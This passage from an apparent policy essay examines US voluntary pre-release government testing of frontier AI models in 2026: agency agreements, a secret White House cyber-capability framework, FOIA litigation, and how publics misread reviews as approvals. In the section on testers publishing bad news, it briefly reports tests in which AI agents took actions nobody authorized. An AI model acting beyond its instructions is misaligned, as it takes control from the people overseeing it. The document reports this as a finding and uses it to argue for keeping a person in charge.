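In May, the center reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

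NIST listed the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and helping the government understand what AI can do and the state of international competition. The announcement mentions no minimum score for models and no power to stop a release. Under the announced terms, a developer could release a model the day after learning that it had done badly, so an evaluation of this kind provides information about a model but doesn't authorize its release.

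In June President Trump signed an executive order that added a separate review. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." Developers can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days' early access to such a model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

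Tech Policy Press points out that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI." The order, however, rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The comparison was unfortunate because many Americans already overrate the FDA's standards, and anyone who applied that belief to AI would also wrongly assume that the reviewers can refuse approval.

The review also covers few products. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review would apply only to American developers' top models and exempt cheaper AI software. An office worker who hears that the government now tests AI may assume the tests cover the inexpensive chatbot her employer just installed.

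The government still has other powers to stop a model, and it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. AI analysts quoted in June also thought that companies might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky. So a voluntary review may hold back some releases, but outsiders can't know which.

### How companies and journalists describe the tests

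The institutes describe their work in dry terms and disclaim any endorsement, but journalists who covered the May agreements used stronger language. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, for example, says the models will undergo "safety testing," whereas NIST's title refers to national security testing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) went further when he wrote about the White House review in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

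| Source | Wording | What a reader might conclude about a released model |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" | Somebody measured something |
| The Decoder | "pre-release access" | Officials saw it first |
| Nextgov/FCW | "safety testing in classified environments" | Officials checked that it was safe |
| Marcus | a framework for evaluating which models "can be released" | Officials allowed the release |

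Marcus is a well-known critic of the AI industry and follows the subject closely. He may have been writing loosely, or he may have thought the review was voluntary only in name. Either way, if he describes the review as deciding which models come out, people who know less about it will probably believe the same.

Developers have been more careful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the government's review of his company's Astra model "productive," according to CBS News (2026). The reviewers could have found nothing, something alarming that OpenAI then fixed, or something alarming that it didn't fix. Altman didn't claim that the model passed, and the review had no pass mark. But a customer who reads that the review was productive will probably imagine a good result.

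Developers can give more detail in a system card, a document they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests it went through. But the developer decides how much of an outside tester's work to include. Readers can't compare the developer's account with the tester's unless the tester publishes one too.

### What an outsider can find out

The American center used to publish assessments of models, but in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop while agencies carried out the executive order. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House also told the center to take down its May announcement. The center kept testing models internally. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing, but it was still not publishing in November.

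The White House finished its own framework by its August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* describes officials preparing to brief the companies, which hadn't yet seen the details. The framework was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way. On September 10, CBS News reported that the text was still secret and that developers didn't have to disclose their results, or even that they had taken part.

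The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Two weeks after the lawsuit, the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus thought revealed the framework "very partly."

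On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter came with an index that describes each document without revealing it. The news site Bot Mutiny summarized the index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026):

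- a seven-page framework for covered models, dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release.

The government argued that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security," and that the lists of partners came from the companies' confidential customer records. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments. The messages are the nearest thing to clearance in the whole set, but they cleared customers for early access, which tells a company nothing official about whether its model is safe.

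| What an outsider might ask | What was public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which developers have agreements with the center? | Five names |
| Which models has it tested? | A total of more than 40 evaluations by May, without a full list |
| Which models does the White House framework cover? | Nothing precise, because the process for setting the threshold is classified |
| What does the framework ask of developers? | Its length and its title |
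| What did the testers find? | Only what the center published before June and what developers choose to mention |

It is also unclear who directs the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, so this is less certain than the halt in publication. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a copy of the Associated Press story, adds that the center had no permanent leader. One director, who had previously worked at Anthropic, lost the job within days in April, and some officials thought the White House removed him because of its feud with that company. The next director resigned after a few months.

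Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may want a capable tester that understands the technology, or it may prefer the civilian center to the security agencies that were taking over.

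If Volokh is right that official decisions are less persuasive when people suspect special interests influenced them, the reporting line to the White House matters even if nobody there has changed any findings. Readers who know about it can't tell whether a model did well or someone removed its bad results.

### What a test can signal when its findings are secret

An institute that doesn't reject any models can't provide the kind of evidence that a strict regulator's approval does. If every large developer submits every new model, the government will have tested the bad models as well as the good ones.

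Under the White House framework, a review may even be a bad sign, because the government selects models for review based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models have a dangerous level of this ability. Of these, 18 meet the threshold for review, as do four of the other 80, and all their developers agree to a review. Then 18 of the 22 reviewed models are dangerous, or 82 percent, compared with 20 percent of all new models. In this example, hearing that a model was reviewed should make a customer more worried about it, not less, until she learns what the reviewers found.

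The one good reason to think better of a tested model without seeing the results is that the testers may have helped to improve it. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious weakness, and testers find it in 20 of them. If the developers fix 15 of those, the chance that a tested model has the weakness falls from 30 to 15 percent, but if they fix none, it stays at 30. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" as an aim but doesn't say how many there have been, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. The center could publish that number without describing the weaknesses.

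People might be able to work out test results from what developers don't mention. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that silence can reveal a lot. If everybody knows that each seller has a test result, the seller with the best one will publish it. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay quiet, so the second best publishes too, and so on until only the seller with the worst result has a reason to hide it.

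Buyers can't treat a developer's silence as a sign of a bad result if they don't know which developers have results. If six of ten developers took part in the review and only the three with good results announced them, the other three would look exactly like the four that never took part. No rule tells developers how to word an announcement, so a developer with a bad result can also mention its "productive" review. A corporate buyer would do better to ignore the review and ask each developer for its own error rates. But Hoeft and colleagues' experiment suggests that some buyers will stop asking once they think someone in authority has checked the system.

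Secrecy also removes the disclaimers a published report can include, such as what the institute tested, what it left out and that the result isn't an endorsement. If the institute publishes nothing, people hear about the test only from the developer or the press and have to guess why officials let the model through. On Volokh's account, attitude-altering slippery slopes start with such guesses.

Two commentators disagree about how much it matters that the White House's AI testing framework is secret. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the point of an evaluation is to have a second party tell the public whether a developer's safety claims hold up, which a secret evaluation can't do. The writer accepts that some details could help attackers but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a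 covered model. In Semafor, the columnist Reed replies, in effect, that this is expecting too much of an evaluation. He thinks hardly anybody expects to be able to certify a model as safe, and that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

Reed is probably right about the purpose, given that the order put the Treasury and the NSA in charge. But that makes the public misreading worse, because if the review exists to prepare the government for what a model can do, the model's release afterward means only that the government has examined it.

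### When testers publish bad news

Testing can also make people more cautious. In 2026 AISI published findings of AI agents taking actions that nobody had authorized. Unlike a chemistry score, such findings are directly relevant to autonomy, because a company deciding whether to let an agent act without approval needs to know whether it follows instructions. Someone who reads that agents went beyond their instructions in tests has a reason to keep a person in charge, even if she had thought well of the product before. If official testing generally led people to accept more autonomous AI, findings like these would counter that effect.

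Publishing several unwelcome findings also gives people some reason to believe AISI when it finds no problems. An institute that never reports a problem might be testing excellent models, or might not be looking hard. The American center also published an unfavorable result, concluding that the Chinese model DeepSeek did worse than American models on accuracy, security and cost. But the center's stated aims include understanding international competition, so a skeptic could suspect it of wanting a Chinese model to look bad. Unfavorable findings about an American developer that cooperates with the center would do more for the center's reputation.

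People may not hear a warning. The developer's announcement that AISI tested its model may reach millions of customers, while AISI's findings probably reach mainly specialists. The same test can therefore reassure customers even when it alarms specialists.

Publishing may also make it harder for an institute to get access to models. AISI depends on the cooperation of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kelly reported that they might withhold their newest systems. A company that expects an embarrassing report has one more reason to do so. An institute that promises secrecy should find it easier to get the models, but then it can't warn anybody outside the government. Lawmakers could avoid this choice by requiring developers to provide access.

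### Whether people think anyone is checking

Testing can start an attitude-altering slope only if people know about it and trust the testers. The evidence on trust is discouraging for the institutes. CBS News cites a poll in which nearly two-thirds of respondents doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. The top choice in the Morning Consult survey was an independent board, and a center that answers informally to the White House is hard to present as independent.

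If government tests work like the seals in Wischnewski and colleagues' experiment, they should reassure only the minority of the public that already trusts the tester. The rest may ignore the tests or, if they suspect favoritism, think worse of a model that did well.

But these polls don't measure what people assume is already happening. Someone can think that the government handles AI badly and still believe that a company needs its permission to release a powerful model. Pollsters could ask, "Before a company releases a powerful AI model, does a federal agency have to approve it?" The correct answer in November 2026 was no. Judging by how many drivers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, a fairly large share might get it wrong. Pollsters could then ask whether AI agents should be allowed to act without a person's approval. If those who wrongly think approval is required were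 more willing to allow this, even after controlling for their general opinion of AI, that would be some evidence for the slope. Telling a random half of the respondents the correct answer before the second question would give better evidence, because it would show whether correcting the belief changes their answer.

### From voluntary tests to compulsory ones

Some people worry about a slope in the other direction, from voluntary tests to strict control. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, was among those who warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow the industry. The article in Homeland Security News Wire also raises the concern that the secret framework could become as prescriptive as a licensing regime.

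Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed that further step on November 10, when they introduced a bill to make reviews of the most powerful models compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model or a substantially modified version before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

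Gottheimer's reasoning doesn't fit an attitude-altering slope very well. He argued that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, so he saw the voluntary system as inadequate, not as proof that government testing is a good idea. The 2026 hacking incidents probably won more support for his bill than the framework, since members of Congress could read about the incidents but not about the framework. Voluntary review may still have made compulsory review more familiar, but there is no sign of that in his remarks.

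If Congress passed the bill, a model's release would start to carry some information about what the reviewers thought. But the bill also lets a developer go ahead if the government doesn't finish its review in time, so the public couldn't tell whether a model came out because the NSA was satisfied or because it was short of staff. Unless the agency had to announce a missed deadline, many people would probably take the release for a pass, as participants in *Law and moral order* did with closed cases.
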